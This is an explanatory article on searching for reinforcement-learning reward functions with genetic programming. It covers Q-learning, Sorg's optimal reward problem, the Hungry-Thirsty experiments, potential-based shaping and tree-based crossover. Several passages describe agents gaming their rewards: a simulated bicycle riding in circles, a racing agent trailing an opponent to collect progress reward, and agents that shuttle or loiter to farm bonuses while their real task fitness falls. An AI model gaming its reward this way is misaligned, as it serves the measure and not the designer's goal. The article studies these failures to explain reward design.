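# Genetic programming as a search method for reward functions in reinforcement learning

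## Reward functions and the problem of designing them

Genetic programming is a search method that starts from a population of random computer programs, scores each one, and builds the next population by recombining and mutating the better ones. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A person normally writes the reward function, the formula that turns events into those numbers, but researchers have also used genetic programming to search for it. The search is worthwhile because a learner often does better at a task with a reward function other than the one that states the task most directly.

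### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In a maze, the state might be the agent's square and the actions the four directions of movement, with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over the long run, not just at the next step. Some tasks are divided into episodes, such as separate games of chess, with a reset after each. Others are one unbroken run. In both cases, the agent's lifetime is the number of time steps it has to learn and act.

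Most agents weigh early rewards more heavily than late ones. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 after a delay of one step and about 0.37 after a delay of 100 steps.

To act well, the agent needs to know which states and actions lead to reward later. A value function is its running estimate of exactly that. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one number Q(s, a) for every pair of state s and action a: the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

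$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket contains a new estimate of the action's value, which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

Take a corridor with two squares, A and B, and an exit to the right of B. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step gives 0. Let γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, and let all the Q values start at 0. On its first trip the agent moves from A to B and learns nothing, since the reward is 0 and B's values are 0. Then it steps from B to the exit, and the update gives

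Q(B, right) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0) = 0.1.

On the second trip, the move from A to B leads to a square whose best action is now worth 0.1, so Q(A, right) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.0099. The step to the exit then raises Q(B, right) to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. After many trips the two values approach 0.99 and 1. The reward's effect spreads back only one square per trip, so in a corridor ten moves long the first square keeps a value of zero until the tenth trip. None of this learning can start until the agent reaches the exit by chance.

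That is one reason agents need to explore. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q value might settle for the first thing that worked. The usual remedy is ε-greedy action selection, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε (0.1 is a common choice) and the action with the highest Q value otherwise. Given endless experience and suitable settings, Q-learning converges on the true values and hence on an optimal policy. In practice experience is limited, and much of what follows depends on how far an agent gets in the time it has.

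An agent learns its value function from experience, but somebody has to supply its reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, draw a parallel with animals, in which rewards correspond to what evolution has hard-wired, such as the relief of hunger, and values to what an animal has learned to associate with those rewards.

### Objective, fitness and agent reward

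Sorg (2011) argues in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, that rewards rarely come from the environment, although textbook diagrams often show them that way. In practice, the designer builds the component that computes the reward, along with the rest of the agent. The designer can therefore choose the reward function for its effects, like any other part of the design.

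When the reward function is a design choice, "what the agent is rewarded for" can mean three different things, which need separate names. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The fitness function scores an agent's whole history of behaviour, and the designer or an automated search uses that score to compare agents. The agent reward is the function the agent learns from, one step at a time.

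In Sorg's example, a designer wants a chess program to win as often as possible, so the fitness function can be the share of games won. The obvious agent reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is also the task reward, because it directly rewards the events that the fitness function counts. But it gives no feedback until the last move, and the learner then has to work out which of dozens of earlier moves contributed to the result. Sorg suggests that it might help to reward the agent for taking the opponent's queen as well, even though the designer does not care about queens. The capture comes before the result, and a player who takes the queen usually goes on to win.

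Capturing the opponent's queen usually helps a chess player win, but not always. A player can take a queen and be checkmated two moves later, and if the reward includes a large enough bonus for capturing queens, an agent that maximises its own reward will accept that trade. Whether the bonus is a good idea depends on its size, the learning algorithm and the number of games the agent gets to play, so it can't be worked out from the rules of chess alone. To find out, the designer trains one agent with the bonus and one without it, then counts wins. This comparison works only because both agents are judged by the same fitness function, even though their rewards differ. If the designer also scored the agents on captured queens, the agent with the bonus could look better because it had been trained to capture them. Sorg uses the term "optimal reward problem" for the task of choosing, from a set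 of candidates, the agent reward whose learner does best by the designer's standard.

A separate problem is that the fitness function may not match the intended objective. Sorg illustrates this with a self-driving car. A designer might begin by punishing crashes and rewarding arrival at the destination, then have to decide whether speeding or changing lanes too often should also count. Designers often discover only afterwards that they defined the goals poorly, for example when the car drives on the shoulder because they never penalised it. Sorg sets this difficulty aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. A search over agent rewards depends on much the same assumption, since it can only maximise the fitness function it is given. If that function counts only arrivals and crashes, a better search may produce a car that uses the shoulder more effectively.

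The fitness function and the reward function also differ in form. Singh and colleagues let the fitness function be any rule that maps an agent's complete history to a number, so it can count wins over a thousand games or penalise a single disaster. The reward has to arrive during the agent's life, in increments the learning algorithm can use.

### Sparse rewards and hand-made dense ones

The task reward is often sparse, meaning that the agent receives the same uninformative number at almost every step. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design for simulated robots, uses as a baseline the simplest sparse reward, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, for example when a gripper moves closer to an object.

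Sparse rewards hinder learning more when an untrained agent rarely succeeds by luck. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1 per cent of the time, its success rate rose to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle of joining matching dots, it started at 2.4 per cent and finished at 2.5. Success there was so rare that the model had almost no good attempts to compare with its bad ones.

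*AlphaCNOT* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to shortening quantum circuits, faced the same difficulty. The task is to turn a matrix into the identity matrix in as few operations as possible, and the natural reward is 1 on reaching the identity and 0 before. An untrained model would solve none of its first episodes, so its reward would never vary. *AlphaCNOT* instead rewarded each step according to how many entries of the matrix still differed from the identity. Once the model could solve the problem, a second phase of training used the natural reward, and the combination beat the distance-based reward alone. The distance-based reward got learning started but did not perfectly match the task.

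An agent can learn from a sparse reward, but training may take longer. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to rotate a crystal to a target orientation. With a sparse reward, a flat penalty of 1 per step and 100 for reaching the target, it trained more slowly than with a dense reward but performed just as well by the end of training. For an agent with a short lifetime, however, slower learning also means a worse result. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes a case from OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 in which a sparse reward caused more trouble. An agent rewarded only for winning and losing trained about ten times more slowly than one with a richer reward, and its progress partly stalled midway.

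So designers write dense rewards, mostly by hand. Even research on automating this work uses hand-written dense rewards as its human baseline. *R^2E*, published in October 2026, compares its method with the dense rewards that the researchers who built two robot-simulation benchmarks wrote for them. In Mathewson's account of Sony AI's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo, the team first rewarded progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its progress reward without risking a collision. The team then added a reward for overtaking.

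To see how common this kind of adjustment is, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with the authors. All eight author groups that described how they had designed their reward had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Eight groups are a small sample from one field, but a later survey had similar results. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said they had designed it by trial and error.

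At least 13 of the 19 driving publications rewarded the agent for following hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely did so, and none of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the goal. Knox and colleagues also tested nine of the reward functions, and seven gave a higher undiscounted total reward to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that never leaves its parking space.

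Experts make comparable mistakes in toy problems much simpler than driving. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward for a small grid world, and 53 per cent produced one whose optimal policy was not the behaviour they wanted. They tended to judge each state and action as good or bad in isolation, whereas the agent adds rewards up over time. Suppose the designer of the corridor task makes this mistake and adds a bonus of 0.05 for every step that ends on square B, because being next to the exit is good. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays on B for ever collects a discounted total of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, while leaving by the exit brings only 1, so the best policy is never to leave.

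Knox and colleagues also object on principle that a designer who changes the reward whenever the agent learns badly is changing the problem to suit the solution. They make an exception for a designer who keeps a fixed statement of the goal and tunes only a separate reward meant to help the agent learn. This is the same separation as in the chess example, and it also lets a computer do the tuning. An inner loop trains one agent on one candidate reward for that agent's lifetime. An outer loop compares the candidates by the fitness of the agents they produce and picks new ones to try.

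In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) used simulated evolution to search for reward functions, though they analysed the results in terms of evolutionary biology. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) supplied the general framework in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which defines a good reward by the fitness it brings an agent across a range of environments. They searched by brute force, scoring every reward in a coarse grid of candidates. This was enough to study the nature of rewards, but it scales badly. With ten possible values per condition, four conditions give 10,000 candidates and eight give 100 million. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) proposed genetic programming as a more efficient search that could use all of the state variables and was not confined to a grid of preset values. He and his supervisors published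 a fuller account as a journal article the same year, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010).

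## The optimal reward function, and how it differs from reward shaping

The solution to the optimal reward problem is the optimal reward function, R*. Sorg defines it as

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\bigr]$$

Here h is a history, the full record of what one agent observed and did in its lifetime, and U is the fitness function. G(R) is the agent G learning from the reward function R, with the same learning algorithm, discount factor and memory for every R. M is the environment, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the history that results when this agent acts in it. Because that history is partly random, 𝔼 averages the fitness over the possible histories. The search set 𝓡 contains every reward function the designer is willing to consider, and arg max selects the one with the highest average fitness.

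Sorg's single M also covers the range of environments in the 2009 definition by Singh and colleagues, because the environment can be drawn at random at the start of the agent's life.

The optimal reward function, R*, depends on the learner and its lifetime as well as on the task, so the designer usually has to estimate it by simulation. To evaluate a candidate reward function, Singh and colleagues drew an environment at random, ran an agent with that reward in it for a full lifetime, computed the agent's fitness, and averaged over many such runs. They repeated this for several learning rates and exploration rates and scored each candidate by its best result, so that none lost merely because the settings suited another.

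### A simple guarantee

J(R) is the expected fitness of the agent that learns from R, and R_T is the task reward. The optimal reward, R*, is by definition the reward in the search set with the highest J, so if the set includes R_T, then J(R*) ≥ J(R_T). This holds for any agent, even one that learns poorly or discounts rewards that the fitness function counts in full.

The guarantee is nearly true by definition, and the optimal reward may only tie with the task reward. The guarantee covers only average fitness in the environments the designer sampled, so the optimal reward may do worse than the task reward on anything the fitness function omits.

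The inequality can fail in real searches, which are approximate. The designer has only an estimate of J for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest estimate may have scored well by chance. If a search scores 3,000 equally good rewards with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will be about three and a half standard errors above the true value. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the winner can be worse than the task reward by at most 2δ, because its score may be too high by δ and the task reward's score too low by δ. More runs per candidate make δ smaller. The designer can also rerun the winner and the task reward on fresh lifetimes and keep the better one.

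A search that samples only part of the set may also never try the task reward. The designer can fix this by including the task reward as a candidate. In practice, researchers have accepted less than the optimum. Singh and colleagues note in their 2010 article that none of their arguments depends on finding the true optimum, only on finding rewards that beat others.

### Why an agent should be paid to drink

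The 2009 experiments included a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Barriers divide a 6 × 6 grid into four 3 × 3 rooms, with gaps between them. One corner always has food and another always has water, which makes 12 layouts possible. Each agent gets a random layout and keeps it for its whole life.

The agent can move in four directions, though moves sometimes fail. It can also eat, which works only at the food, and drink, which works only at the water. After a meal, the agent is not hungry for one time step. After a drink, it is no longer thirsty, but has a 10 per cent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, so it is in effect the number of meals, and drinking adds nothing to it.

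The agents used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and a discount factor of 0.99. They could see their position, their hunger and their thirst, but the reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. A candidate reward was therefore just four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. Singh and colleagues scored 3,240 candidates over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, the same grid world on which Niekum and colleagues later tried genetic programming. This was the best reward:

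| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

They compared it with two versions of the task reward. The simple version gives a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, and it did very badly. The flexible version allows any two numbers, one for when the agent is not hungry and one for when it is, and it did better.

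The difference between the two versions probably comes from exploration. All the Q values start near zero. If every hungry step gives a small negative reward, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it keeps trying new ones. With a reward of zero for hunger, the agent can rely only on its occasional random actions to find the food. The flexible task reward encourages exploration in the same way as the best reward overall, so it is the fairer comparison. The best reward still performed better, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

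Singh and colleagues defined the thirst penalty as the gap between the two numbers in the top row, here −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. They ignored the bottom row because the agent is almost always hungry. Every reward that beat the flexible task reward had a positive thirst penalty, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04.

Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. With the task reward, it can learn to drink only if it happens to drink, reaches the food before its thirst returns, and eats. Neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart. Even if every move succeeds, the chance of still being able to eat after five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. For opposite corners, which are at least ten moves apart, it is about 35 per cent. The reward for the meal must then spread back through the Q values to the drink, one step per trip, as in the corridor example.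 A thirst penalty gives the agent a better reward as soon as it drinks, whether or not a meal follows. The agent therefore learns to drink early, and is more often able to eat when it comes across the food.

Too large a penalty has the opposite effect. Some candidates kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life than the best reward did, but they produced lower fitness. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the rewards making relief from thirst so valuable that the agent did not eat often enough. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent takes five thirsty steps to walk from the food back to the water. At a penalty of 0.04 per step, the walk adds a penalty of 0.2, which is less than the reward for one meal. At 0.4 per step, it adds a penalty of 2, while a single meal gives a reward of at most 1. An agent that has not yet learned to eat several meals per visit would therefore get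 more reward by staying at the water.

Only a narrow range of penalties beat the flexible task reward. A designer who correctly guessed that water deserved a bonus could easily have made the bonus too large and produced a worse agent. This is a good reason to search for the bonus's size instead of guessing it.

### The argument from bounded agents

Sorg gives a general explanation for results like this. An agent that can maximise the task reward gains nothing from a different reward. Real agents are bounded, meaning that limits on their time, memory, model or planning keep them from the best policy. A different reward can therefore recover some of the performance lost to these limits.

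The claim about unlimited agents follows from the definitions. If an agent already earns the highest possible expected fitness, no reward function can raise it. Few agents meet this condition, because they would have to maximise expected fitness over their whole lives, including the time they spend learning. Q-learning's convergence on an optimal policy is not enough, because an agent that starts to behave perfectly at step 70,000 of a 75,000-step life has already missed most of its chances to gain fitness.

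The agent also has to add up rewards in the same way as the designer. Sorg notes that designers often train agents on discounted rewards and then judge them on undiscounted ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 that arrives after 150 steps counts as only 0.66, so an agent that must choose between them will take an immediate reward of 1. This choice maximizes the agent's discounted return but lowers the designer's measure of fitness by 2. A different reward function could help even if the agent's learning and planning were perfect.

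Sorg tested the claim by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent, a simulated bird, lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see the worm, learns a model of the environment from experience, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needs to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward for an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same situation.

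At planning depths of 8 and 9, the task reward was already optimal. At depth 0, the agent acted at random whatever its reward, so a different reward didn't help either. At the depths in between, the reward found by search helped, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. These results fit the claim that unlimited agents gain nothing from a different reward, and suggest that severely limited agents may gain nothing either.

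It is hard to dispute that real agents are bounded, since the real world is too large for any agent to model or learn exactly, but some agents are more tightly bounded than others. More computing power or a longer life brings an agent closer to the best policy for the task reward, so another reward can improve it less. If a reward found by search improves one agent, the improvement may disappear with a stronger agent.

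These two premises show only that a bounded agent has room to improve, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Sorg concedes that it isn't obvious why a new reward should help, since an agent that is bad at maximising the task reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. The claim that it helps therefore needs evidence, which Sorg provides using agents whose picture of the world is wrong.

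In one experiment, the bird could no longer see the worm unless it was on the same square, and its planner treated what it could see as a complete description of the world. With the task reward, it kept going back to places where its model wrongly predicted food, and it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps. An agent acting at random ate 6 per 1,000 steps. With the best reward the search found, the bird ate about 75 per 1,000 steps, although its model was as bad as before. The novelty term had by far the larger weight in this reward, and it made the bird visit the corridors systematically. An agent that also kept track of which corridors it had checked ate about 115 per 1,000 steps.

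In another experiment, the grid had a dark room in the middle, and the agent could not tell the room's two squares apart. The best reward penalized the agent for visiting places where its predictions tended to fail, so the agent went around the room. It ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 under the task reward. The best possible agent that avoids the dark room eats hardly any more.

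So a different reward can sometimes compensate for an agent's limits. Sorg built each environment to expose a particular weakness and then chose reward features to address it, so these experiments can't show how often this works in general. Sorg also held the rest of the agent constant. The bird with a better memory did better than the bird with a better reward, so a designer who can remove a limit should probably do that first.

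The search also takes a lot of computation, since it simulates a great many lifetimes to find a reward for an agent that may be too weak to plan eight steps ahead. This makes sense if the designer can do the work once, in advance, on faster machines than the agent will have. Evolution may have worked in a similar way. Sorg cites an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that people fear even harmless snakes because people are bad at telling snakes apart, and testing whether a snake is dangerous can be fatal. The built-in fear makes up for missing information that people can't safely collect.

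### Reward shaping and the bicycle that rode in circles

Designers used reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, long before anyone defined the optimal reward problem. The extra rewards could teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

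The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and the goal at the far end. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step forward. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. The example has no discounting, so the agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

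The remedy is to charge the agent for going back exactly what it earned for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, gave the general form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

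$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's row, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal can also have a potential of 9. A forward step between the four positions still gives a reward of 2, but a backward step now gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

This form never changes which policies are optimal, because the added rewards cancel out along any path. Over n steps they come to

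$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. The sum therefore telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. In a task that ends, giving every final state a potential of zero prevents the first term from favouring one ending over another.

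The corridor from the previous section illustrates the cancellation. A bonus of 0.05 for every step that ended on square B, next to the exit, made it optimal to stay there for ever. If the designer instead gives B a potential of 0.05 and gives A and the exit a potential of 0, staying on B for one step adds 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.0005, and staying for ever adds a discounted total of −0.05. Leaving by the exit adds 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. The shaping lowers the return by the same amount either way, so leaving is optimal because it earns the reward of 1 at the exit.

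Klassen also gives a proof in terms of Q values. If Q*(s, a) is the true value of an action under the task reward, its true value under the shaped reward is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. The same relation holds for the values of any other policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task reward. The relation also suggests setting Φ(s) to the value of state s under the best policy. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of exactly zero, and the agent has almost nothing left to learn about the future. Designers don't know those values, but they can estimate them, for example from the distance to the goal.

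Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy for at least one combination of environment and task reward. A designer who knows the environment may still find other additions that are harmless there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

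### Shaping as a set of starting values

Potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing a Q-learning agent's initial Q values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the task reward but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q values in each state s. Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, each update changes their Q values by the same amount.

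In the corridor, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all Q values at 0, the shaped agent's first move from A to B changes Q(A, right) by 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.05) = 0.00495. The other agent gets no shaping reward, but its values on B start at 0.05, so its first update is also 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.00495. The two agents' values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Both agents therefore rank the actions alike and, under ε-greedy selection and most other common rules, choose them with the same probabilities.

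Wiewiora's result explains both the safety of shaping and its weakness. A potential gives the agent a first guess about which states are good, and experience gradually overwrites it. A bad guess does no permanent harm if the agent has unlimited time, but it can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora warns that when Q values start too low, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they start too high in a deterministic environment, the growth is only polynomial. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still offer something that starting values do not in continuous state spaces.

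The result also helps explain the best reward in Hungry-Thirsty. In a task without an end, subtracting 0.05 from every reward is potential-based shaping with a potential of 5 in every state, since 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. It has the same effect as starting all the Q values 5 points higher, which is why it makes the agent explore. The thirst penalty cannot be produced by potential-based shaping. To subtract 0.04 for every step spent thirsty, a potential would have to be 4 in thirsty states and 0 in the others. It would then also subtract 4 when the agent drinks and ends its thirst, which equals the total discounted penalty for staying thirsty forever. The reward that the search found does not subtract this 4, so the agent keeps the benefit of drinking.

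### When the best shaping reward is not good enough

Shaping does not change the optimal policy, but a bounded agent may never reach that policy or may compute the wrong one. The bird that could not see the worm planned with an inaccurate model of its world, and the policy that was best under that model left it stuck. Singh and colleagues argue that the bird needed a lasting change in behaviour, which shaping can't provide because its influence fades. They make the same point about changing environments, where the effect of a shaping reward may fade before the behaviour it encouraged becomes useful.

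Sorg identifies another limit of shaping, which affects agents that plan. Suppose an agent compares possible futures H steps long. By the telescoping sum, shaping changes the total for each future by γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The starting state is the same for all of them, so the adjustments can differ only if the final states do. Two routes that end in the same place receive the same adjustment even if one runs along the edge of a pit, whereas a general reward can penalise being at the edge.

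Whether this matters depends on what the planner gets wrong. If its only fault is that it stops after H steps, a perfect potential fully corrects this by supplying the value of everything beyond the last step. Sorg shows that no other reward can do better then. This applies to the bird that could see the worm but not plan far enough, although finding the perfect potential would have meant solving the task first. Practical planners also make errors before the last step. Many estimate an action's value from a few random samples, and one unlucky sample can make a good route look bad.

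Sorg tested such planners in 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. One planner sampled only two outcomes for each action. Sorg used the same gradient-based method to tune a potential-based reward and a general reward for this planner, and the general reward gave better results at every planning depth from one to four. Deeper planning made the tuned potentials less useful, because it created more places for errors that the potentials could not correct. In a version of the maze without random movement, agents that used a different planner and general rewards came close to optimal behaviour at all planning depths.

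In the board game Othello, Sorg gave the general and potential-based rewards the same 64 features, one per square of the board, and the general reward still did better. General rewards therefore don't seem to need more adjustable numbers to do better, although they had more in the mazes, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The potentials in these experiments were only the best that the tuning found, so better ones may exist. But the argument about routes with the same endpoint doesn't depend on the tuning, and it explains why potential-based rewards are sometimes not enough.

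### What a designer gives up

With potential-based shaping, a badly chosen potential can at worst slow learning. The agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles, and if it learns for long enough, it ends up with a policy that is optimal for the task reward. But if the task reward leaves out something important, shaping preserves that mistake.

A general agent reward has no such protection. The policy that maximises it may be useless for the task, and the only evidence for it is the fitness measured in the search, for one kind of agent, with one lifetime, in one set of environments. In Klassen's row with the one-sided bonus of 3 for moving forward, agents with very short lives might reach the goal sooner with the bonus than without it, and a search that tested only such agents could pick it. Given a longer life, the same agent could discover that it gains reward by going back and forth.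 It would then get better at maximising its reward while its fitness fell. More learning eventually brings an agent with a potential-based reward closer to optimal behaviour under the task reward, but it may take an agent with a general reward further away.

Some exploration bonuses fall between reward shaping and the optimal reward function. Several algorithms give the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried, and make the bonus smaller with each attempt. Kolter and Ng's bonus is proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. Such a bonus changes the optimal policy at first, so it is not shaping in the strict sense, but it fades, and the task reward eventually determines the optimal policy. The bonus makes up for missing experience but not for weak planning. As Sorg points out, the proofs that these methods work assume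 an agent with enough computing power to find the best policy for its reward.

A designer can also automate the search and keep the protection of shaping by searching only over potential-based rewards. Elfwing and colleagues did this in 2008, using artificial evolution to choose shaping rewards along with other settings of the learning algorithm. This improved the agent's performance, and Singh and colleagues describe the study as the closest to their own. Sorg calls the method genetic programming, while Singh and colleagues call it a genetic algorithm, a term that usually refers to evolving fixed-length lists of numbers. "Genetic algorithm" is probably the better name, because the search chose among potentials from a family with adjustable parameters. Genetic programming can change the form of the reward expression as well as the numbers in it.

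## How genetic programming searches for a reward expression

An evolutionary search can only find rewards that can be expressed in the form it uses to store candidates. In their survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) compare the three main families of evolutionary algorithms. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms mostly evolve lists of numbers, whereas genetic programming evolves programs. The search treats these programs as data when it cuts and splices them, and runs them to measure how good they are.

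### Reward expressions as trees

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. In Hungry-Thirsty, the simple task reward is 1 − h, where h is 1 if the agent is hungry and 0 otherwise. Its tree has a minus sign at the top, with 1 on the left branch and h on the right. The expression (1 − h) + 0 has a plus sign at the top, with the tree for 1 − h on the left branch and 0 on the right. Any node, together with everything below it, is a subtree and is also a complete expression.

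Before the search starts, the designer picks the primitives, the parts that make up the trees. The ends of the branches are inputs, such as h and t, or constants. The inner nodes are functions such as addition, multiplication or "if". Every function must accept any value the others return, so designers usually replace ordinary division with a version that returns a fixed number when the divisor is zero. The primitives and a limit on tree size define the search set 𝓡, so the search cannot produce a thirst penalty if the designer leaves out t.

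The system builds the first population of trees at random. It picks a function for the top of each tree, then fills the branches with functions, inputs and constants until it reaches a depth limit. A common method extends every branch to the limit in half the trees and lets branches stop early in the other half. It also varies the limit between trees, so that the population contains many sizes and shapes. Most of the resulting expressions are useless as rewards. For example, t × t would reward the agent for being thirsty. The designer can also add a few sensible expressions to the population. The task reward, 1 − h, is an obvious choice because including it guarantees that the search will test it.

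### Selection, crossover and mutation

The search then scores every expression and picks parents for the next generation, usually by tournament. In each tournament, the system draws a handful of expressions at random and takes the one with the highest fitness. Because only the ranking matters, a single outstanding expression can't fill the whole next generation with its children, but an expression that is only slightly fitter than its rivals wins as surely as one that is much fitter.

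Crossover makes a child from two parents. The system copies both, picks a random node in each, and replaces the subtree at the first parent's node with the subtree at the second's. Mutation replaces a subtree of a single parent with a new random one, though some recent systems have a language model write the change instead. The system also copies some parents unchanged into the next generation.

*Expressive Genetic Programming*, a conference tutorial by Spector and McPhee (2017), shows a small run that aimed to recover the formula y = x³ − 0.2 from data points. The only primitives were the four arithmetic operations, x and the constant 0.1. The population had 1,000 programs. Crossover produced 80 per cent of each generation, copying 10 per cent and mutation the rest. The best program in the random first generation was equivalent to 0.1x²/(1 − x²) − 0.1, a poor fit. By generation 5 the best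 one simplified to x³ − 0.1x − 0.1, which has the right leading term. In generation 22 the search found x³ − 0.1 − 0.1, which subtracts 0.1 twice because no other constant was available. Genetic programming often produces constants awkwardly, since it must assemble them from parts or find them by chance through mutation.

Program size rose and fell during the run. The best programs of generations 0 and 5 had 15 nodes each, the best of generation 12 had 51, and the final answer had nine. The 51-node program contained 0.1 − 0.1, which is zero, twice. Such padding is common and doesn't lower a program's score. It can also protect the useful parts, because a random cut is more likely to land in code that does nothing. Programs tend to keep growing, so designers impose limits. In this run, no program could be more than 17 levels deep after crossover.

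Spector and McPhee also describe automatic simplification, which makes random deletions and keeps each one that leaves the program at least as good. They report that this reliably shrinks evolved programs and can improve their performance on new data. The method is harder to apply to rewards because checking a reward means training agents again, whereas checking a formula against data points takes almost no time and gives an exact answer. For a reward that depends only on h and t, retraining is unnecessary if the shorter expression gives the same number in all four combinations, because the agent receives the same rewards from both.

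### One crossover by hand

Suppose two expressions in a Hungry-Thirsty population become parents:

- Parent A is (1 − h) + 0, the simple task reward with a useless zero attached.
- Parent B is (−0.04 × t) + 0.5, which pays 0.5 on every step and takes off 0.04 when the agent is thirsty.

Parent B is a bad reward, because an agent trained on it has a reason to drink and none to eat. But it contains a useful piece. If crossover replaces the 0 in parent A with the subtree −0.04 × t from parent B, the child is

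(1 − h) − 0.04·t.

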